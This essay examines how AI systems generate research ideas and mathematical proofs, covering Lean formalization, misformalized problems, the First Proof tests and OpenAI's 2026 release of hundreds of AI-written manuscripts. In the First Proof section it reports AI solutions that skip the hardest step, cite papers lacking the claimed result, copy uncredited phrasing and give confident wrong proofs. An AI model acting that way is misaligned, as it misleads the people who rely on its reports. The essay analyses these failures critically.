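AI systems are very good at producing candidate research ideas in bulk. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to each write one idea about prompting, or finding better ways to word a language model's instructions. An AI agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics, and a language model rewrote all the ideas in the same style to hide their source. Expert reviewers rated the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty on average and the human ideas 4.84, on a ten-point scale.

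The contest was slightly uneven. The AI system generated 4,000 ideas on each topic and submitted those it ranked highest, although only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct. Most of the researchers thought of an idea on the spot, and on average they placed it only in the top 43 percent of their own past ideas. The reviewers also had trouble agreeing. Si and colleagues split them into two halves and tested whether both halves picked the same best and worst ideas. The halves agreed 56.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 66 percent for the NeurIPS reviewers of 2021. The best AI judge agreed with the human reviewers only 53.3 percent of the time.

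To test the ideas in practice, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea to carry out. People had written 19 of the ideas and the AI system had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the choice of data, but not the central method. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing whose ideas they were. The table shows average scores out of ten before and after the ideas were carried out.

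| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI system's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. They also ended lower on every measure, but with so few projects that difference could be due to chance. The reviewers' comments suggest why the first scores were too generous. One reviewer called an untested idea exciting provided that the experiments showed a significant improvement, and reviewers in the second round could see whether they had. Some AI ideas had also promised more than was feasible. Six proposed having people, often native speakers or other experts, evaluate the results, and the researchers replaced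 this with automatic scoring. Removing those six ideas from the analysis did not change the conclusion.

An idea's overall score before the work was done barely predicted its score afterward, which is the most worrying result for anyone who hopes to judge research by reading proposals. The correlation, reported in an appendix, was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 none. With about 20 ideas in each group, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The study covers one narrow kind of research and an AI model that newer ones have long surpassed, so it cannot settle how good AI ideas are now. The result is more informative about reviewers, who would still struggle to predict how ideas turn out if a better model wrote the proposals.

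In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) draw most of their evidence from comparing AI research proposals with published papers, rather than from asking reviewers. They gave six language models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with papers that people published in the first eight months of 2026. A language model summarized each proposal and paper by its problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution, and another step counted the matches, giving more weight to rare ones. Human papers matched one another on only 11 to 14 percent of this weighted total, and the AI proposals reached about 18 percent of the human level. The proposals were much more likely to share a paper's problem or motivation than its approach. Producing up to 17 times as many proposals did not close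 the gap.

Scoring proposals by whether they match what people went on to do is a doubtful test of taste, since a brilliant idea that nobody else had would score nothing. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to compare proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The experts gave the lowest marks to the AI proposals that resembled no human paper, which suggests that these were mostly weak ideas rather than missed opportunities. But the experts were still judging untested ideas. The matching scores may also be a poor guide to differences between models. In machine-learning systems, with no assigned topic, Llama 4 Scout, from April 2025, scored 4.3 percent, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from July 2026, scored 1.4 percent. A threefold difference in taste in favor of the older model would be surprising. Several of the models tested were also small and cheap, so the strongest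 AI systems might do better.

### Training a model to have taste

An AI system might learn good taste from examples even if people cannot specify it. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) defines taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas that could have a long-term scientific impact, and uses citations as evidence of impact. One model, Scientific Judge, learns to predict which papers other scientists will cite more. A second, Scientific Thinker, learns to propose ideas that Scientific Judge rates highly. Scientific Judge's predictive ability extended to later years and to fields absent from its training. It also extended to comparisons between papers with similar topics, dates, authors and institutions, so the model had learned more than to favour famous laboratories.

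Citations have a major advantage over reviewers' opinions because anyone can count them later to check whether a prediction was right. But they are an imperfect measure of value, because scientists also cite fashionable work, useful software and sometimes papers they think are wrong. Thinker's proposals received higher ratings for potential impact than those of other strong AI systems, but some may be ideas that the Judge overrates, since a measure can become less reliable once a system optimises for it. Researchers would have to carry out the proposals before anyone could count their citations.

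Si and colleagues suggest the more direct approach of training models on the results of past experiments to estimate whether an idea will work before anyone tries it. In the two-project example, such a model would supply the 10 or 13 percent chance of success. Researchers could test its forecasts against later results, but the model would not establish that success was worth 100. AI judges may also pay too little attention to an idea's value. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI-written reviews, compared with expert reviews, focused on technical validity and neglected novelty.

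The companies that build AI systems have not yet handed the choice of research problems over to them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a research organization in which, by mid-August 2026, AI agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour, but people still set the research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI sorted the agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it.

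That fraction may understate the agents' influence, because OpenAI measured it by the amount of text, and a decision to drop a project takes few words. Agents also write analyses that people may read before they decide. But OpenAI says that, for now, people still choose what to work on, and it expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

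## From an informal question to a machine-checked theorem

Once researchers have chosen a question, mathematics offers the strongest check on the answer. Somebody first has to formalize the question, and usually the proof too, by translating it into a language such as Lean. A proof assistant checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement, so people still have to read that statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof, to confirm that it matches the original question.

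### Sphere packing in eight dimensions

The sphere packing problem is to find the largest share of space that identical balls can fill without overlapping. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska solved it in eight dimensions, where the best arrangement is called E8. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team that included Viazovska began translating her result into Lean in March 2024.

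The team started by defining a packing as a set of ball centres and a positive distance r, with any two centres at least r apart. Each ball then has radius r/2. They defined density as the fraction of a large region that the balls cover, in the limit as the region grows without bound. The sphere packing constant is the smallest number that no packing's density exceeds.

A small slip here could ruin the whole project. If somebody had typed r instead of r/2 for the radius, the balls around the E8 points would overlap and cover all of space, so their density would be 100 percent, the maximum possible. The theorem that E8 is the best packing would still be true, but it would be easy to prove and would have nothing to do with Viazovska's discovery.

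The team defined E8 as the set of all points whose eight coordinates add up to an even number and are either all whole numbers or all halfway between whole numbers. The closest of these points are √2 apart, and the team had to prove this separation before they could use the points as a packing in Lean. The proof also showed that their definition of a packing was not so strict that no arrangement could meet it. Some other choices mattered less, because just about all reasonable formulations of the problem are equivalent, as *The work of Maryna Viazovska* (2022) explains.

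The main theorem can then be stated in one line of Lean, as an equality between the sphere packing constant in dimension 8 and the density of the E8 packing. On paper, Viazovska's theorem also gives that density as π⁴/384, or about 25 percent. The Lean statement does not include this number, so certifying it would require a second theorem.

### Filling in the proof

Viazovska's proof builds on a 2003 result by Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies, who showed that any function with certain properties gives an upper bound on the density of every packing. Viazovska found a function that gives a bound of exactly π⁴/384. E8 has that density, so no packing is denser than E8.

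The team wrote a blueprint, a detailed plan in ordinary mathematical language that divides the argument into lemmas, smaller theorems used to prove the main one. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so volunteers could work on later lemmas before anyone had proved the earlier ones. The main theorem counts as proved only when no "sorry" remains in its proof or in any result it depends on.

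The team had to make some decisions that a paper can skip. Viazovska defined her function using integrals along paths in the complex plane, and she did not specify the paths because the choice makes no difference to the result. In Lean, the paths had to be specified, and the team chose rectangular ones because Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained the theorem they needed for rectangles.

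The code had reached about 20,000 lines when the startup Math, Inc. ran its AI system Gauss on it. Gauss used the blueprint and the existing code to fill every remaining gap in five days, which brought the total to 80,000 lines. Later editing cut this to 60,000. People had written the definitions and the main statement before Gauss started, and Lean's kernel checked the finished proof.

The check establishes the theorem but does not show that every step of the 2016 paper is right. The blueprint replaces part of Viazovska's argument with a later proof by Seewoo Lee, a member of the team. Hariharan and colleagues were still investigating how closely Gauss's code follows the blueprint.

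AI systems are taking over more of these steps. In 2024, experts still had to translate Olympiad problems into formal language before Google DeepMind's AlphaProof could attempt them (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, *From Solvers to Research*, 2026). An employee of Math, Inc. told Scientific American that when the company went on to sphere packing in 24 dimensions, it gave Gauss only the paper. AI systems can also compare a formal statement with the original wording. Jiang and colleagues say that a score from such a system may reduce the work of review but does not establish that the two mean the same thing. Someone who knows the intended question still has to read the formal statement to check that they do.

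### A correct answer to an easier question

A misformalized problem can be much easier than the one its author meant. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems. A website now collects them, and volunteers have written many of them in Lean. Early versions of Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, could only try to prove statements that people had already formalized, according to *Formalization of Erdős problems*. In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave Aristotle problem 124, and it returned a proof that Lean accepted.

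The problem starts with a set of whole numbers, each at least 3, such as 3, 4 and 7. Subtracting 1 from each number and adding the reciprocals of the results must give at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the total is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The powers of each number form a list, and the question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from these lists, with no entry used twice.

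In the version that Aristotle solved, each list begins with 1, because any number to the power of zero is 1. This makes the problem easy. Merging the lists in order of size gives 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. For any entry x greater than 1, the powers of 3 below x add up to at least (x − 1)/2, the powers of 4 to at least (x − 1)/3 and the powers of 7 to at least (x − 1)/6, which together make at least x − 1. Each new entry is therefore at most one more than the sum of everything before it, so the possible totals have no gaps.

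In 1996 Erdős and three co-authors asked a harder question, in which the lists leave out 1 and may have to start at an even higher power. The argument then fails immediately, since the first entry is 3 and no entries add up to 1 or 2. Aristotle's proof left that question open. Erdős later restated the problem more loosely, and nobody can be sure whether he meant to allow the 1s. Mathematicians had to go back to Erdős's papers to decide how much Aristotle had solved.

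Lean's conventions can cause similar trouble. *Some Junk Theorems in Lean* collects absurd-looking statements that are formally true, some because of how Lean handles division and subtraction. In Lean, any number divided by zero is zero. This saves authors from proving that every denominator is nonzero, and it is harmless if readers know about it. But if an engineer formalizes "the average error is at most 1 percent" by defining the average as the total error divided by the number of tests, an untested system would pass because its average error would be zero.

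Large-scale searches make such mistakes more important, because a system that tries hundreds of statements will tend to solve the ones that are accidentally easy. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) reports an AI agent that resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems with proofs checked in Lean. If, hypothetically, errors had made 2 percent of those statements easy, that would be about seven problems, almost as many as the agent solved. A low error rate among the statements could therefore still mean a high error rate among the solutions.

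### What people learned from Kepler and liquid tensors

Formalization can also settle real doubts about a proof, although nobody had seriously doubted Viazovska's theorem. The three-dimensional version of sphere packing is the Kepler conjecture, which dates from 1611. It is difficult partly because infinitely many different arrangements are equally good, as de Laat and Vallentin (2016) point out in *A Breakthrough in Sphere Packing*. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on a huge amount of computer calculation. After several years of work, a panel of twelve referees reported that they were 99 percent certain it was correct but could not certify all of it.

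Hales responded by organizing a project to formalize the proof. During the project, he and his colleagues published a list of errors in the original text, none of which invalidated the proof. They completed the formalization in 2014 using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle, so readers no longer had to trust the original programs or the referees' ability to check the whole proof.

In December 2020 Peter Scholze challenged the Lean community to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, on which they were building a new approach to geometry and analysis. The proof was so intricate that he could not keep all its parts in mind at once, and he worried that other mathematicians would trust his reputation instead of checking the details. Johan Commelin led the effort, known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment. The volunteers verified the hardest part in about six months and finished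 the whole theorem in July 2022.

Along the way, Commelin found that a simpler construction could replace a difficult result the proof had used. Scholze said that he now better understood why his own argument worked. People gained these insights by struggling with the proof, and might have missed them if an AI system had filled the gaps in five days. An AI system could also look for simplifications, but somebody would have to ask it to, because the kernel accepts any correct proof, however clumsy.

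### Proofs that experts have to read

Without a formal proof, somebody has to read the argument and judge it. First Proof, a series of tests run by mathematicians, gives AI systems research problems whose solutions nobody has published. In the second and third rounds, the organizers ran the systems themselves and had experts grade the answers.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
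| Problems | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Systems | Open to anyone | 4 | 5 |
| Solved by the best system | 6 | 6 of 9 analysed | 9 |
| Solved by at least one system | More than half | 7 | 10 |
| Judges | Informal discussion | About 30 referees | 30 reviewers |

In February the organizers first tried publicly available AI systems themselves. These produced confident proofs of all ten statements, but Howlett (2026) reported in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that only two were correct. A nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed. OpenAI believed that six of its ten solutions were probably right, but mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of the six. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that correctness is hard to establish on such problems without expert review. Google DeepMind's Aletheia had the best entry, with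 six correct results according to Avigad (2026) in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reported that the entrants together solved over half of the problems, though some entrants had human help.

The June round was stricter. At least two referees graded each of 39 solutions from four systems (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. For two more, the best solution needed substantial repair. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that the system of that name, which calls AI models many times for each problem, solved six of the nine problems in its analysis at about $350 each. GPT-5.5 Pro, queried once per problem, solved four and cost about $12 per problem.

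The referees repeatedly found solutions that covered routine steps in meticulous detail but passed over the hardest one, sometimes by calling it a "standard argument" or citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result. Lean would have caught these gaps, because its kernel requires every step, but it would not have detected that solutions to one problem took phrases and even labels from the problem author's earlier paper without citing it.

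By October the systems had improved. First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil had solved nine of the ten problems and that GPT-6 Astra, used on its own, had solved seven. The organizers now deducted points for wrong answers, to encourage systems to admit when they had no solution. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, a system built on Claude Opus 5.5, solved three problems and declined to answer five. Another system, built on a model that anyone can download, made major errors in every solution it submitted. Running Astra on all ten problems cost $36, while grading the five systems took thirty experts two days. If proofs keep getting cheaper, the main limit will become the time of people able to read them.

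### From 249 pages to twelve statements

OpenAI used formal proofs to reduce this burden when it released ten results on long-standing open problems on 1 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of Astra found the arguments using about $2,000 worth of tokens. People then worked with the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model formalized each argument in Lean.

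The manuscripts fill 249 pages. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), OpenAI also published a file that lists twelve main results and gives each formal theorem's name, location and axioms. The proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms, and the ten main files contain no "sorry". A reader who trusts the checker can skip the arguments and check whether the twelve formal statements match the claims in the manuscripts.

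Twelve statements can still take a lot of reading, because each depends on definitions. One of the easier results concerns multicolour Ramsey numbers. When every pair of points is joined by a line in one of k colours, the Ramsey number is the smallest number of points that guarantees a triangle with all three sides the same colour. For two colours it is 6, so a reader can test the formal definition by checking that it gives 6. Astra's theorem shows that the number grows roughly as k raised to a multiple of k, a statement most mathematicians could read without help.

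Another result disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that certain groups, or algebraic descriptions of symmetry, are uniquely determined by objects called von Neumann algebras. To check this statement, a reader must know which groups the conjecture covers and whether the formal definition of these algebras is right. Few people can do that. When OpenAI released the results, its file listed their review status as "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not begun.

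OpenAI had taken a different approach in May, when one of its models disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. OpenAI sent the argument privately to mathematicians, and nine of them wrote a 19-page companion paper. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* says that the company's own AI system later formalized the disproof. Expert readers take longer, but they can explain an argument and connect it to other work, whereas the kernel only accepts or rejects it.

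The number of statements is also growing quickly. OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts covered 372 problems, and 42 percent of these came with complete Lean certificates. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

### Why a valid proof may not fit the library

A formal proof of the right statement may still be hard for others to build on. Avigad calls the formal proof of Viazovska's theorem "close to worthless" on its own, because nobody doubted the result. The team had wanted to understand it better and to add definitions and lemmas to Mathlib for later projects to use. Math, Inc. finished the proof in secret, after the team had spent nearly two years on the plan and the code that made Gauss's success possible.

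Anyone who needs only the final theorem of a formal proof can cite it and ignore the code. But somebody working on a different problem is more likely to need one of the lemmas, and will have to find it, understand it and fit it to the definitions in Mathlib. If the lemma uses its own definition of a familiar object, somebody must first prove that this definition agrees with Mathlib's.

Gauss's code made this difficult. Hariharan and colleagues found many small definitions with few or no lemmas for using them. Gauss repeated similar passages instead of writing one general lemma, proved special cases of theorems already in Mathlib, and included a separate proof that 4 = 2 + 2. Other proofs ran to hundreds of lines, which made them slow to check and hard to repair when the library changes. Gauss did prove one general result about modular forms, the functions used in Viazovska's construction,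 that the main theorem did not strictly need.

The proof in 24 dimensions was longer still. Scientific American gives its length as about 120,000 lines and EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* gives it as more than 200,000, perhaps because some counts include the eight-dimensional code. Math, Inc. (2026) says that Gauss shortened its code from a peak of 500,000 lines to about 200,000 for release. Shorter code is easier to maintain, but shortening it automatically does not settle which lemmas belong in a shared library or how general they should be.

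Generating the eight-dimensional proof was easier than cutting it from 80,000 lines to 60,000. The team is now rewriting Gauss's code to Mathlib's standards. Gauss proved that one can change the path of an integral for the shapes used in Viazovska's argument. The team hopes to extend this result to a broader class of paths so that people working on other problems can use it.

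## What mathematicians value beyond a correct theorem

Proofs certify more in mathematics than in any other field. If mathematicians still want something that a proof doesn't give them, people in other fields will probably want it too.

### Theorems and understanding

William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, wrote that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. He was replying to an undergraduate who had asked on the website MathOverflow what someone less gifted than Gauss or Euler could contribute. David Bessis quotes the reply in *The fall of the theorem economy*. Thurston thought that even Fermat's Last Theorem matters less for what it states than for the mathematics people developed while trying to prove it.

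Two correct proofs of the same result can differ in how much they explain. In the eighteenth century, the town of Königsberg had seven bridges joining four pieces of land, and people wondered whether a walk could cross every bridge exactly once. A computer could try all 5,040 orders of crossing the bridges, find that none works and turn the search into a proof that Lean would accept. Leonhard Euler instead counted the bridges at each piece of land. Someone who passes through a place uses one bridge to arrive and another to leave, so every place except the start and end of the walk needs an even number of bridges. All four places in Königsberg had an odd number (5, 3, 3 and 3), so the walk is impossible. Lean would accept this proof too, but Euler's argument also explains the result and applies to any other town.

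Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, considers Theorem 0.5 of a paper he never submitted to a journal the second best result of his career, although it was "shockingly easy to prove". The theorem belongs to Garside theory, a branch of algebra that grew out of the study of braids. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to exist and finding a language that made it easy to express. He did most of this with two definitions, numbered 2.4 and 9.3. Both appear in a 700-page book on the subject, and Bessis used the second to settle a well-known conjecture. Settling the conjecture made his reputation, but he thinks the definitions were better mathematics.

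Lean would have accepted Definition 9.3, but also countless useless definitions in its place. A definition makes no claim that could be false, so a proof assistant can only check that it makes sense in the formal language.

Mathematicians have nevertheless given most of the credit to people who prove theorems. Bessis thinks this worked well for a long time because people could rarely solve a famous problem without a new idea, so a solution was good evidence of one. Peter Scholze, whose theorem became the subject of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, says he cares most about definitions but that nobody finds the right ones by pure thought. A mathematician needs a problem that cannot be solved without a new concept. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, said in an interview that a problem is "kind of a proxy for measuring progress".

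A proxy like this can fail if an AI system solves problems without producing ideas that others can use. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI gave mathematicians hundreds of cases to judge.

### The release of 6 October 2026

The results came from an unreleased OpenAI model that had already produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize problems worth $1 million each. The problem is to determine whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement of 21 September, said that the model had resolved more than 100 other open problems since its training began on 28 August, a pace that surprised the company's mathematicians.

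The October release was larger, and reports of its size differ because they count different things. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes 722 manuscripts sorted into 372 families. A family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Many reports described the 372 families as 372 solved problems, although some of the results are only partial.

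Reports differ on how many of the main results have a Lean proof, though both counts are below half. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 solved problems with a formal proof, or 34 percent of 372. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), written after the first corrections, put the share of main results with a formal proof at about 42 percent, or roughly 156. OpenAI had promised to keep adding formal proofs, which may explain the difference.

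OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one of them, the model solved about 9 percent. The true figure could be higher, since International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says OpenAI published only results it considered significant enough.

A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, such as a plus in place of a minus. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. The three came from the group without Lean proofs, according to the blogger thezvi (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*. Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, would have rejected the faulty step.

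OpenAI revised fourteen other manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and an outdated citation among the changes. Thezvi does not say whether any of these papers had a Lean proof. Formalization would not have caught the outdated citation, or a claim in the text that went beyond the formal theorem.

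Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the results with Lean proofs first. That would have spared readers some false proofs, but the Navier–Stokes solution shows that a formal proof can still leave them confused. OpenAI released it in September with a paper and a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the paper. Hansen believes the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, anyone reading the paper to learn why the theorem is true is studying an argument that Lean has not checked.

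### How mathematicians received the papers

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the October manuscripts in his field. According to Infobae, he told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant and that only one of those had a Lean proof. This is weak evidence that important results were less likely to have one. If 42 percent of results had Lean proofs, distributed at random, a group of seven would include at most one such proof about 13 percent of the time. Even if a kernel had checked all thirty papers, Buzzard would still have had to pick out the seven, because a certificate is little help in choosing what to read.

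Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the abstracts of OpenAI's papers, which filled about 40 pages. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), published in late November, Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile had a better impression of the papers he looked at, which he thought cited other people's work better. These are a few people's reactions to a few papers, so they cannot show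 how many of the 722 are unreadable.

The strongest praise went to a result about the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals 0) control how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero has a real part, or horizontal coordinate, of exactly 1/2. Until October, nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. In its manuscript, OpenAI claims that no zero has a real part greater than 7/8.

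Such a limit would mean that the standard estimate of the number of primes below x is off by at most about x^(7/8), ignoring factors that grow much more slowly. For example, there are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below 10⁸⁰, and the estimate would be off by at most roughly 10⁷⁰. The full Riemann hypothesis would reduce that bound to about 10⁴⁰.

In *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, Roberts quotes Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, as saying, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal." He could recognize the claim's importance at once because mathematicians had spent more than 160 years working out why the zeros matter. For this result, OpenAI departed from the fixed procedure it used for most of the problems, and people edited the manuscript to make it easier to read.

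### Objections to using open problems as tests

On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 27 Fields medallists published an open letter called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", according to El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica*. By October, 28 medallists and more than 8,000 other mathematicians had signed it. The signatories object to AI companies using open problems as a benchmark for new models. They warn that this may close off lines of research early without producing new techniques, questions or understanding.

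The worry makes sense if Thurston was right about what problems are for. A famous open problem draws people into a subject, and they often learn more from failed attempts than from the final answer. An unreadable proof removes much of the reward for trying without giving people the ideas they would have found along the way.

Peter Woit puts the complaint more harshly in *Slopocalypse*. Mathematicians earn credit for solving problems, which is only a proxy for new understanding, and he accuses OpenAI of grabbing as much of that credit as it could. He argues that a company trying to improve its model would have learned more from fewer problems and readable solutions. Woit is guessing at the motive. OpenAI says it expanded these tests because its model scored too well on the existing ones for them to measure further progress.

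Credit for the Navier–Stokes solution is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University accused OpenAI of building on his work with Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, without acknowledging it. OpenAI denies this. A Lean proof cannot show whose ideas went into it.

Sixteen researchers drafted the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics after a conference in September 2025, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. According to the Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*, the declaration warns that researchers may give priority to questions that suit AI methods, because university budgets are under pressure and technology companies have money. The declaration also insists that mathematicians can still choose whether and how to use AI, in a passage quoted in Math Scholar's *Mathematicians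 address artificial intelligence* (2026). *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, 2026) likewise urges mathematicians to protect their intellectual autonomy, partly by building software and other infrastructure suited to academic work. The shift they fear is a forecast, but a plausible one, because AI companies can most easily demonstrate progress on problems with clear formal statements.

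### Attempts to set rules for releases

After the open letter, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They instead formed an independent group, AGMAI, as its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* explains. AGMAI's nine members accept no payment for the work. One of them, Martin Hairer (2026), says in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that apart from ordinary confidentiality they have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public. He has also warned that it would be naive to expect AI companies not to twist the group's statements for publicity.

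AGMAI received more than 600 replies when it asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, published on 29 September 2026, begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. It also cites a long-standing norm that a paper's authors should understand its argument, have checked it themselves and take responsibility for it. A Lean proof can do much of the checking, but people still have to understand the argument and take responsibility for it.

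AGMAI asked companies that go ahead anyway to give details of the model, the prompts and the computing power used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI said it had drawn on AGMAI's advice. It published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families and the average amount of computing per result, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. But it did not release the prompts or the amount of computing used for each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. AGMAI left it to other mathematicians to judge how well OpenAI had followed its recommendations.

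OpenAI has also not said which problems the model failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants it to publish them, because without them nobody can tell what kinds of problem are beyond the model. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the solved questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suspected the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

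Where the questions come from affects what the results mean. Solving a problem that people have failed to solve for fifty years is strong evidence of ability. A system that can pick its own questions may favour ones it can already answer, and its success rate would then be weak evidence of how it would do on questions that people care about.

### What a settled answer is worth

Critics of the release can underestimate the value of just knowing that a statement is true. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. Computer scientists had already proved many theorems that begin "if the Unique Games Conjecture is true". If the proof is right, they can delete that condition, whether or not anyone understands why the conjecture holds. That would help everyone who relied on the conjecture,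 even if being beaten to a proof is painful for the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz. She had worked towards one for as long as her husband, Scott Aaronson, has known her.

An answer can also change what people work on. On 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that no algorithm can solve a certain kind of problem much faster than known methods do. If the disproof is right, researchers who stopped looking for faster algorithms because of the hypothesis now have a reason to look again.

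The October release also claims a faster way to multiply matrices, or square tables of numbers. The best earlier method needed about n^2.37 steps for a table with n rows, and the new one needs about n^2.25. Doubling n multiplies the number of steps by about 4.8 instead of 5.2. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the advance to Bob Beamon's record-breaking long jump. Nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice, so for now its value is theoretical.

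Explanations can also come later. In the 1970s John McKay noticed that 196,883, a number from the study of symmetry, was one less than 196,884, which appears in the study of modular forms. The two subjects seemed unrelated, and mathematicians called the idea of a link "moonshine". Richard Borcherds eventually proved the link was real and won a Fields Medal in 1998. A correct but baffling AI proof could similarly prompt mathematicians to look for an explanation. In a companion paper, nine mathematicians explained OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture about distances, and OpenAI says the disproof has already inspired further work.

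But somebody has to want to write the explanations. Nine people for each of the 372 families would come to more than 3,300 contributions, though many of the results would need far less attention. Bessis fears that few will volunteer, because mathematicians reward whoever gets a result first and give little credit for tidying up afterwards. He expects formal mathematics to split into two layers, one that people understand and one of theorems they know are true from proofs nobody has understood. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on the new results, which would help with the cost but not the lack of credit.

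Explanation cannot begin while a proof is secret. Along with the October disproof, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Three days later, many mathematicians at a meeting at the Royal Society in London criticized the AI companies' secrecy and impenetrable papers. Buzzard told the meeting that the companies were doing only one part of the job.

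### Why ready-posed problems fell first

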